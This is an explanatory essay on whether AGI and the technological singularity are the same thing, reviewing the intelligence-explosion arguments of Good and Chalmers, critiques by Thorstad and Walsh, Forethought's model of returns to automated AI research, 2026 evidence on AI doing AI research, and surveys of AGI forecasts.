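The reverse case starts with a system that is better than any human at AI research. It thinks of new training methods, writes the code, runs the experiments and recognizes misleading results. But it can't run a school, settle a tenancy dispute or write a good novel, and it does most office work badly.

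An AI that isn't an AGI by nearly any definition might still start an intelligence explosion. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, uses "seed AI" for a system good enough at AI programming to set off self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence. It notes that such a system may not have to be an AGI at first. The writer Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about any AI that could automate human research and development.

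Suppose the system designs a better AI researcher, which designs a better one still, and each round takes less time than the last. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when "machines begin accelerating their own evolution", and by that definition it has begun without AGI. If the singularity requires superintelligence, it hasn't begun yet, and one of the later systems will have become general by the time it does. The runaway process would then have produced AGI, rather than AGI starting the process.

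The loop might also produce only better and better AI researchers. The field of AI would then become incomprehensible to outsiders, but the rest of the world would go on much as before. That would not be the singularity von Neumann had in mind.

AI research may be too varied for a narrow system to excel at, since it involves planning, writing, mathematics and a good deal of judgement. But that depends on which abilities tend to occur together, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "AGI". Today's systems are a reason to doubt it, because they are excellent at mathematics but have poor memory.

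Marcus argues against Altman and Musk that we haven't reached the singularity, because it usually means "a step beyond AGI" and AI still fails most of his tests for AGI. His inference works for a singularity that requires a system better than people at everything, but not for one that starts with a system that specializes in AI.

### A singularity in human brains

In the last case there is no advanced AI, and computers remain ordinary tools throughout. Neuroscientists develop a treatment that greatly improves memory and reasoning in adults. The first people they treat include other neuroscientists, who then understand the brain better than their teachers did and develop a stronger treatment in half the time. After several rounds, the treated people invent things nobody else can understand, and untreated people can no longer predict the next decade.

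Vinge would have called this a singularity, since improving the brain biologically is one of his four routes to it. In his 1983 column, which Wood quotes, he wrote that "whether our work is cast in silicon or DNA will have little effect". Wood adds that this route has its own feedback loop, because people with enhanced brains could design further enhancements.

Such people would probably build an AGI eventually, but the singularity would then have come first and caused the AGI. It doesn't matter that this route looks slow compared with AI, because the question is whether the two are the same thing, and we would still call this event a singularity if it happened. Only a definition that requires machines, such as Wood's own four-part definition, excludes it.

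AGI could still be the typical cause of a singularity. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge described a singularity as likely but "not at all a sure thing", and listed AI as one of several possible paths to it.

### When the equation is true by definition

AGI and the singularity are not the same thing under their ordinary definitions. An AGI could be too expensive to cause a singularity, and enhanced brains could cause one without AGI. The two could arrive on the same day if a new AGI redesigned itself within an hour and left everyone behind by evening, but they would still be separate events, with the first leading quickly to the second.

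AGI and the singularity can be defined so that they are the same thing, because "singularity" has several meanings. LessWrong's entry on the term gives meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

| Stipulation | What becomes true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI is a system that can improve itself without limit | Any AGI has the ability to start a runaway process | Whether its owners let it, and whether a singularity could come from enhanced brains |
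| The singularity is the creation of AGI | Full identity | Whether anything else in the world changes |
| An AGI is better than people at everything, and the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence | Building an AGI is enough for a singularity | Whether enhanced humans get there first |
| The singularity is the era around the arrival of AGI | The two always come together | Whether the era is very different from the one before |

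Even under the first stipulation, AGI and the singularity are not quite the same thing, because a system that *can* improve itself without limit might never be switched on. The stipulation also makes AGI much harder to recognize, since no score on a test of office work or puzzles could show that a system had this ability. Physical limits may prevent any system from ever having it.

The second definition has the opposite drawback. If "the singularity" means only that someone has built an AGI, then building the system that costs $400 an hour is the singularity. Someone who accepts this has to give up the idea that a singularity must transform the world, and that idea is why most people were interested in the singularity.

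### How the two ideas merge

AGI is defined by ability and the singularity mostly by the pace of change. The French site Nouveaux Mondes, in *Intelligence artificielle générale et singularité*, warns that confusing them means treating a hypothesis about pace as a simple question of performance. A teenager's height and growth rate are also different measurements, even if most people become tall through a growth spurt. A new model's good benchmark result is evidence of ability, so a commentator who responds that "this is the singularity" has switched to a claim about pace.

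The phrase "human-level" is also confusing, because people read it as "at least human-level in everything". Suppose an AI scores 180 for programming and 20 for long-term memory, on a scale where a person scores 100 for each. If both scores rise by 10 points a year, memory will reach 100 after eight years, when programming will be at 260. A system that is at least human-level in everything is therefore likely to be far above human level in many things. AISafety.info expects real AI to develop this unevenly.

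On this strict reading, AGI arrives late and is already close to superintelligence, which makes it easier to equate with the singularity. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast, for example, introduced AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". Early AGI researchers expected machines to go past the human level, but as a later step. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", so there is no reason for the singularity to happen exactly when machines reach it.

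The third source of confusion is that people build a predicted consequence into the definition. An older version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* flatly described AGI as something that "would be capable of recursive self-improvement leading to rapid emergence of ASI", or artificial superintelligence. This combines a description of AGI with a forecast about chips, costs and research. The forecast may be right, but a reader who learns the term this way will take the forecast as part of its meaning. To that reader, someone who says AGI might arrive without an intelligence explosion seems to have misunderstood the term, when they actually disagree with the forecast.

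Crowcroft told Live Science that conflating the singularity with AGI is a "deliberate confusion" that feeds the hype. Some companies do gain from it, since a product sounds more exciting if it might be the singularity. But the mistake is evidently easy to make in good faith, since Lara and colleagues slipped from one term to the other in an academic paper, and Wood did so in a chapter meant to clear up confusion about the singularity.

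## The argument that AGI would lead to a singularity

AGI is not the same thing as the singularity, but it could lead to it. In the classic argument that it would, people build a machine as intelligent as themselves and use it to build a more intelligent one, and the process repeats until machines are far more intelligent than people. The early steps are fairly safe assumptions. It is more doubtful that machines could keep improving machines after the easy ideas had run out, and researchers have begun to quantify this.

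### From Good to Chalmers

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Set out in full, his argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
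3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, which would be an intelligence explosion.

Good's machine is already a superintelligence, so his argument doesn't cover an AGI that merely equals people. The argument also has a gap before its last step, because a machine might be better than any human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap for the first such machine in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed that machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. As a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The argument needs a further assumption for later generations, because people didn't design them.

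Chalmers's own version starts at the human level:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond human level soon after.
3. If there is AI beyond human level, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Human-level" here means at least as intelligent as an average person, and "beyond human level" means more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A superintelligence is about as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels. The published paper does define them, but the comparison with a mouse provides no way to measure a machine's intelligence.

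Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Superintelligence could therefore arrive sixty years after AGI and still fit his claim, though most people would not call that an explosion.

Every line of the argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the argument trivially true. But he counts resource shortages as defeaters, and admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the means to use it is blurry. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument but expect a shortage of chips to prevent a singularity.

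### Human-level AI

The claim that AGI *would* lead to a singularity doesn't depend on premise 1, which only predicts that human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

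The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer can do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that the argument for a singularity doesn't require an ordinary computer. If brains exploit unusual physical processes, engineers could build machines that exploit them too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems right here, since a machine that designs better machines would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The argument from evolution is shakier, because human intelligence may have needed enormous luck.

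### Beyond human level

Chalmers defends premise 2 by asking how people will build the first human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if it is easy to improve and the improved method gives more intelligent results. The usual way of making human-level intelligence, having children, is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

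The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that AGI would lead to a singularity quickly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he points out that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task, after which more tuning doesn't help. He credits the recent successes of deep learning largely to bigger datasets and bigger networks.

However, using bigger datasets and networks is one way of extending the method, and developers have also improved the algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Walsh also doesn't really reject premise 2. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to "painfully" program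 much of it themselves.

Rejecting premise 2 outright requires believing that human intelligence is close to the highest possible, or that our ability to build intelligence ends exactly at our own level. Either would be a strange coincidence. Walsh remarks that human intelligence is only one point on a scale that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us, so runaway growth has no reason to start there. His point about the scale is also a good reason to think that progress won't stop there.

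### The step to superintelligence

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If the first machine beyond human level is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, and each machine can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence more than doubles after eight generations and grows a hundredfold after 49. This assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

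If each gain is instead half the one before, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that even small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

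Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether gains would remain large over dozens of generations. The example also equates intelligence with the ability to design, though Turing presumably had more intelligent contemporaries who couldn't have designed a computer. I think most readers would agree that both objections succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

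Walsh considers the difference between doing a task and getting better at learning one of the strongest points against a singularity. A system that becomes excellent at recognizing speech doesn't thereby improve the algorithm that taught it. People can likewise learn to play the piano but can hardly learn to learn faster, and average raw scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over a century. But developers can change any part of a model and train a new one, which people can't do with their brains. Walsh could also say in 2016 that deep learning had contributed nothing to deep learning, but language models now write code and training data for their successors.

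### Doing without "intelligence"

GPT-5's psychometric scores ran from full marks to zero, which makes it doubtful that machines have a single quantity called intelligence that could explode. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without it. He needs three things:

- an ability G that improves itself, in the sense that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G
- people who can create a system with more G than they have
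- another ability H, which we care about, that rises when G rises far enough

G might be programming ability, and H the ability to solve scientific problems. If better programmers can write still better programmers, then G grows explosively, and H grows with it.

This version makes it clearer how the argument could fail. G might explode while H stays the same, as with the AI researcher that can't run a school or settle a tenancy dispute. Chalmers replies that a system with enormous G doesn't need H if it can create other systems that have it. A brilliant programmer who is hopeless at chemistry may still be able to write a good chemistry program. He admits that it's an open question how many abilities would follow in this way, and being happy is a less likely candidate than doing science.

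Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth looks steady on a logarithmic scale, so changing the scale can make an apparent explosion disappear. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds.

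Thorstad's argument about transistors is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to say what will grow and why that growth would matter. A useful candidate is the amount of research that AI systems can do.

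### Harder fish and more anglers

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence because it predicts unusually fast growth for an unusually long time. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most accounts of an intelligence explosion require even faster growth. His main reason for doubt is that ideas become harder to find once researchers have made the easier discoveries.

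Adjusted for inflation, every billion dollars of drug companies' research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In computer chips, a given amount of research produced only an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971.

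Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because discoveries get harder to find no matter who is looking. But total research output can still grow if enough researchers are added. Chips kept improving at their old pace for four decades because companies put about 18 times as much effort into them. In an intelligence explosion, the added effort would come from AI itself, since every improvement in AI would increase the amount of research it can do.

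Nick Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad accepts this formula but not Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low. For instance, a system trained on a small database might gain a lot from the whole Library of Congress, but that limited gain doesn't show that improvements would keep coming.

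### Returns to research

The Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expresses this contest as a number, beginning with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two systems. This takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it needs only three, they take a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The tipping point is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling needed.

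More generally, let *r* be the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. (The earlier toy calculation instead used *r* for the ratio between successive gains.) Software has "doubled" when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking, either because each copy of a system needs half the computing power or because each copy does better work.

For software to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the rate at which research gets done. Dividing the first factor by two gives

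time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

When *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. When *r* is below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
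| Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | 53 years | 10 years | 40 months |

With *r* = 2, all later doublings together would take about 41 months, which is the runaway case *p* = 1.5 of the general growth law. With *r* = 0.7, a thousandfold gain would take longer than most people's working lives. Research gets harder in both cases, so diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough.

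A feedback loop that slows down could still have a large effect if it starts fast. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guesses that fully automated research might cut this to a month or two. Starting from one month with *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 32 times as efficient in ten months, before the slowdown became obvious.

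This may be why some philosophers take a middle position. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change AI systems enough in a short time to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis itself against recent philosophical critics, and roughly half of the paper is empirical.

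### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats *r* as constant, but *r* would fall to zero as software approached the best possible program for a given chip. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought expects plenty of room for improvement, partly because the first systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation for training than a human brain performs while growing up.

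The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research. In practice, a thousand copies of one system may all try the same idea at once. Davidson and Houlden include this effect in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, along with the distance to the limits of software and the size of the initial speed-up.

The size of that first speed-up is hard to estimate. Once a company has trained a leading model, it can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects this to rise to millions. But if a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

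Another omission is that companies would probably keep buying chips and designing better ones, which would speed up the loop. Eth and Davidson also imagine governments slowing AI down when progress feels too fast and easing off when it feels too slow, as many did with Covid restrictions. In their scenario, this accidentally holds growth near *r* = 1. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to a singularity. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might not want to build successors. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't block the research, for fear that another country would get there first.

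Another difficulty is that doubling the "software" in the definition of *r* need not double anything like intelligence. Making twice as many copies of a mediocre researcher doesn't make any of them better. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, objects that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. A large *r* implies explosive growth in the amount of research, but getting from there to minds as far above us as we are above mice takes a further step. That step is reasonable if the research goes into making systems more capable, but the formula doesn't include it.

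### Estimates of *r*

The estimate of *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms improve by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers grows by 7 per cent, *r* is about 4. Forethought makes this calculation for algorithms in general but doesn't have much confidence in it. Most of its other figures come from Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows how long a second doubling would take if the first took 12 months.

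| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 14.3 months |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 11.3 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 9.8 months |
| Learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 | 9.3 months |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | 7.3 months |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 7.1 months |

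Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, which spans the tipping point. Early work by Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. These figures also rest on rough proxies. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, regardless of their skill, and it measured how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the loop depends at least as much on how efficiently the system runs.

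Thorstad cites chips as a prime case of diminishing returns. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5, far above the tipping point. There was no explosion because the loop was open, since better chips helped engineers design chips but didn't double the number of engineers.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They raise them because better training combines with other improvements, such as better tools for the model, and because measuring efficiency alone misses new abilities. Each correction could raise the estimates by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year.

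At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 71 per cent as long. The data are therefore compatible with both a quick fizzle and an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's later model doesn't provide independent confirmation, since they say that both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

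The last adjustment matters most. If researchers found better algorithms mainly because they had more chips to experiment on, then a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon have to wait to run their experiments. Each new generation of hardware also let researchers test ideas at a scale nobody had tried before. With fixed hardware, they might run out of easy ideas sooner than they did in the past.

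Forethought has several replies. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on prompting and scaffolding, which need little computing power.

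The strength of these replies depends on whether small experiments remain informative. If they do, each gain in efficiency lets developers run more experiments, which can lead to further gains. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, as Hassabis has warned, and a test at the largest scale uses all of a company's chips, however efficient the algorithm. GPT-4 showed that developers can predict how a known method will perform when they scale it up, but it is harder to predict which new method will be best.

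Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They can use part of the gain to make the model ten times larger and the rest to finish in a third of the time, about 20 days. Eth and Davidson argue that if every run is a little shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

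Thorstad would answer that a single bottleneck is enough to limit the speedup. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't change, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and nobody will make all of those thousands of times faster overnight. For the software loop, though, a tenfold limit would still allow a decade of progress in a year. That limit would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but perhaps not in Vinge's.

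### AI doing AI research in 2026

In the model, AI does all the research. Evidence from 2026 shows how far the leading companies had moved towards this. As a baseline, Forethought cites a 2024 test by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI's o1-preview made real progress on two of seven kinds of AI research task.

Anthropic published an index of research automation in September 2026. It found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The company also looked for a sustained twofold acceleration and did not find one.

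These two results are more compatible than they may seem. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90 per cent of it to make the pace ten times as fast. Automation could therefore rise steeply for a while with little visible effect, and then matter much more as the last human tasks disappeared.

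The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This is also a company's measurement of its own product. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

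"Well-defined" is an important restriction, because much of research is deciding what to work on and whether a result means anything. Kirgis and colleagues tested this from outside the companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

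Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have come out since. But Ethan Mollick later saw a similar failure in Claude Fable 5.2, which produced a competent 182-page paper but couldn't identify which parts to leave out. If judgement improves more slowly than engineering, it will become the tenth of the process that limits the overall speed.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was "not currently strong enough" for an explosion. That could change, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work AI does, and Anthropic's figure for this rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Chan and colleagues, who wrote the September paper on an explosion, include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who can see more of the companies' internal results than outsiders can. But their employers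 benefit when people think their systems are close to a breakthrough, so their concern is better evidence that an explosion deserves serious consideration than that one will happen.

### Whether the loop needs AGI

AGI would not be enough for any of this. The "Competent" level of *Levels of AGI* requires the performance of a median skilled adult, and Chalmers's first premise requires only that of an average person. An average person can't improve a leading AI model, and it isn't obvious that a million of them could. Walsh asks which human a machine would have to surpass before runaway growth began, and the answer isn't clear from the argument. Even an AGI that was a first-rate AI researcher might be too expensive to run in large numbers, or might arrive when *r* had already fallen below 1.

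The loop doesn't strictly need AGI either. Forethought's model starts with systems that can do everything a remote worker does in AI research and development, which is a broad job but leaves out most of what people do for a living. Chalmers goes further and notes that self-improvement could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, if it could design a better one, though he knew of no practical example. Jürgen Schmidhuber had described such a program, the "Gödel machine", but nobody had built one.

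The loop could therefore start before AGI arrives, and tests of general intelligence might not give any warning. Their results could be unremarkable even while software inside one company was doubling every few weeks. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend that companies continuously measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, starting before research is fully automated.

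## Forecasts of AGI and of what follows it

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to well past 2100. Much of this spread comes from differences between the questions, because an AI that passes four set tests is likely to arrive long before machines that can do every job. Fewer surveys cover what happens after AGI. In those that do, most experts treat superintelligence as a separate step that would probably take more than two years.

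### When forecasters expect AGI

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, in which researchers gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047.

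AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast date had moved to 2042. But the researchers had answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a system that is on the market and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as a human. The $400-an-hour system in the earlier thought experiment would just meet that price limit but could never count as HLMI.

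The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass four tests, including a school maths exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" question also requires it to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

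The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could still be very bad at most other jobs. In November 2026 the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The group also invites the public to make forecasts, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the results of the previous year's exercise.

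| Target | Who answered, and when | Middle estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI Futures staff, November 2026 | 2027 | |
| "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 | Must pass four set tests |
| Human-level AI | Ray Kurzweil, for decades | 2029 | |
| Better than humans at every cognitive task | Volunteers in AI Futures' 2025 exercise | 2030 | |
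| "First general AI system" | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 | Must pass set tests, one of them physical |
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 experts, 2012–13 | 2040 | No major disruption to science |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers in all, December 2024 | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| People merge with machines | Ray Kurzweil, since 2005 | 2045 | |
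| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers in all, 2023 | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| The same | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | The same |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 | Feasible, even if nobody does it |
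| The same | AI Impacts, 774 researchers, 2023 | 2116 | The same |

Kurzweil puts the singularity 16 years after human-level AI, so he clearly doesn't regard the two as one event.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent. On the same assumption, the experts were 75 per cent sure of AGI by 2065. If we draw a straight line between the two dates, the overall chance passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since one can't strictly combine medians in this way.

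Different definitions explain many of the differences between the forecasts in the table, but not all of them. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had a much easier target than HLMI, because machines only had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Its respondents still chose 2060, while AI Impacts' respondents had chosen 2061 for *every* task in 2016. It also matters who answers. The volunteers in AI Futures' exercise, who presumably follow AI closely, expected machines to beat people at every cognitive task 12 years before the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected HLMI. HLMI is somewhat harder, because it includes physical work and has to be cheap, but that may not account for the whole difference.

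### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap in the table is between the answers to two questions from the same survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The first group answered 2047 and the second 2116.

The date for machines that can do every occupation should, if anything, be earlier than the date for machines that can do every task, because occupations are made up of tasks. The survey's instructions also excluded any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

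The gap has appeared in every round:

| Asked in | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts is much smaller for early dates. In 2023, researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. The wording therefore affects the 50 per cent date far more than the 10 per cent date, and the 10 per cent date matters most to anyone preparing for AGI to come soon.

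Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, describe the occupations question as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That would be a neat explanation, since companies can take decades to adopt a technology. But it can't be right, because the survey told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The review also misquotes the tasks question, giving it Müller and Bostrom's wording about "most human professions", which makes the two questions look less alike than they were. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and its human authors found and corrected other errors of this sort.)

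Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. The researchers answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before they estimated a date for full automation. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may think of many more obstacles than someone who reads the abstract phrase "every task". This is a guess, and according to Portfolio, the people who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large either.

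AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. Showing the disagreement is surely right, but combining the answers is more debatable, because it would average two dates that can't both be right. Even so, it would be better than the usual practice of quoting 2047 and leaving out 2116.

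### What they expect after AGI

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machines existed, then asked how likely it was that there would soon be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave lower median estimates of 5 and 50 per cent.

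In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. So the typical respondent in both surveys thought superintelligence was a real prospect but didn't expect it straight after AGI.

AI Impacts has also asked survey respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be "broadly correct". The argument, as summarized in the survey, is roughly that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. In 2023, 29 per cent of respondents rated the argument likely or quite likely to be correct (a probability above 60 per cent), 24 per cent thought the chance was about even, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely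 or quite unlikely.

So a small majority gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct. They did not necessarily expect an explosion, because the argument is only that the loop could cause one if AI did nearly all research. A researcher could think the argument quite likely to be correct and still doubt that AI will ever do that much of the research.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 online poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers separately about AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. AGI already exists, said 22.3 per cent (23 people), while 26.2 per cent (27) said the same of recursive self-improvement and 5.9 per cent (6) of superintelligence. At least 17 of the 23 must therefore think AGI exists without superintelligence, and at least four researchers must think AI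 is already improving itself although AGI does not yet exist.

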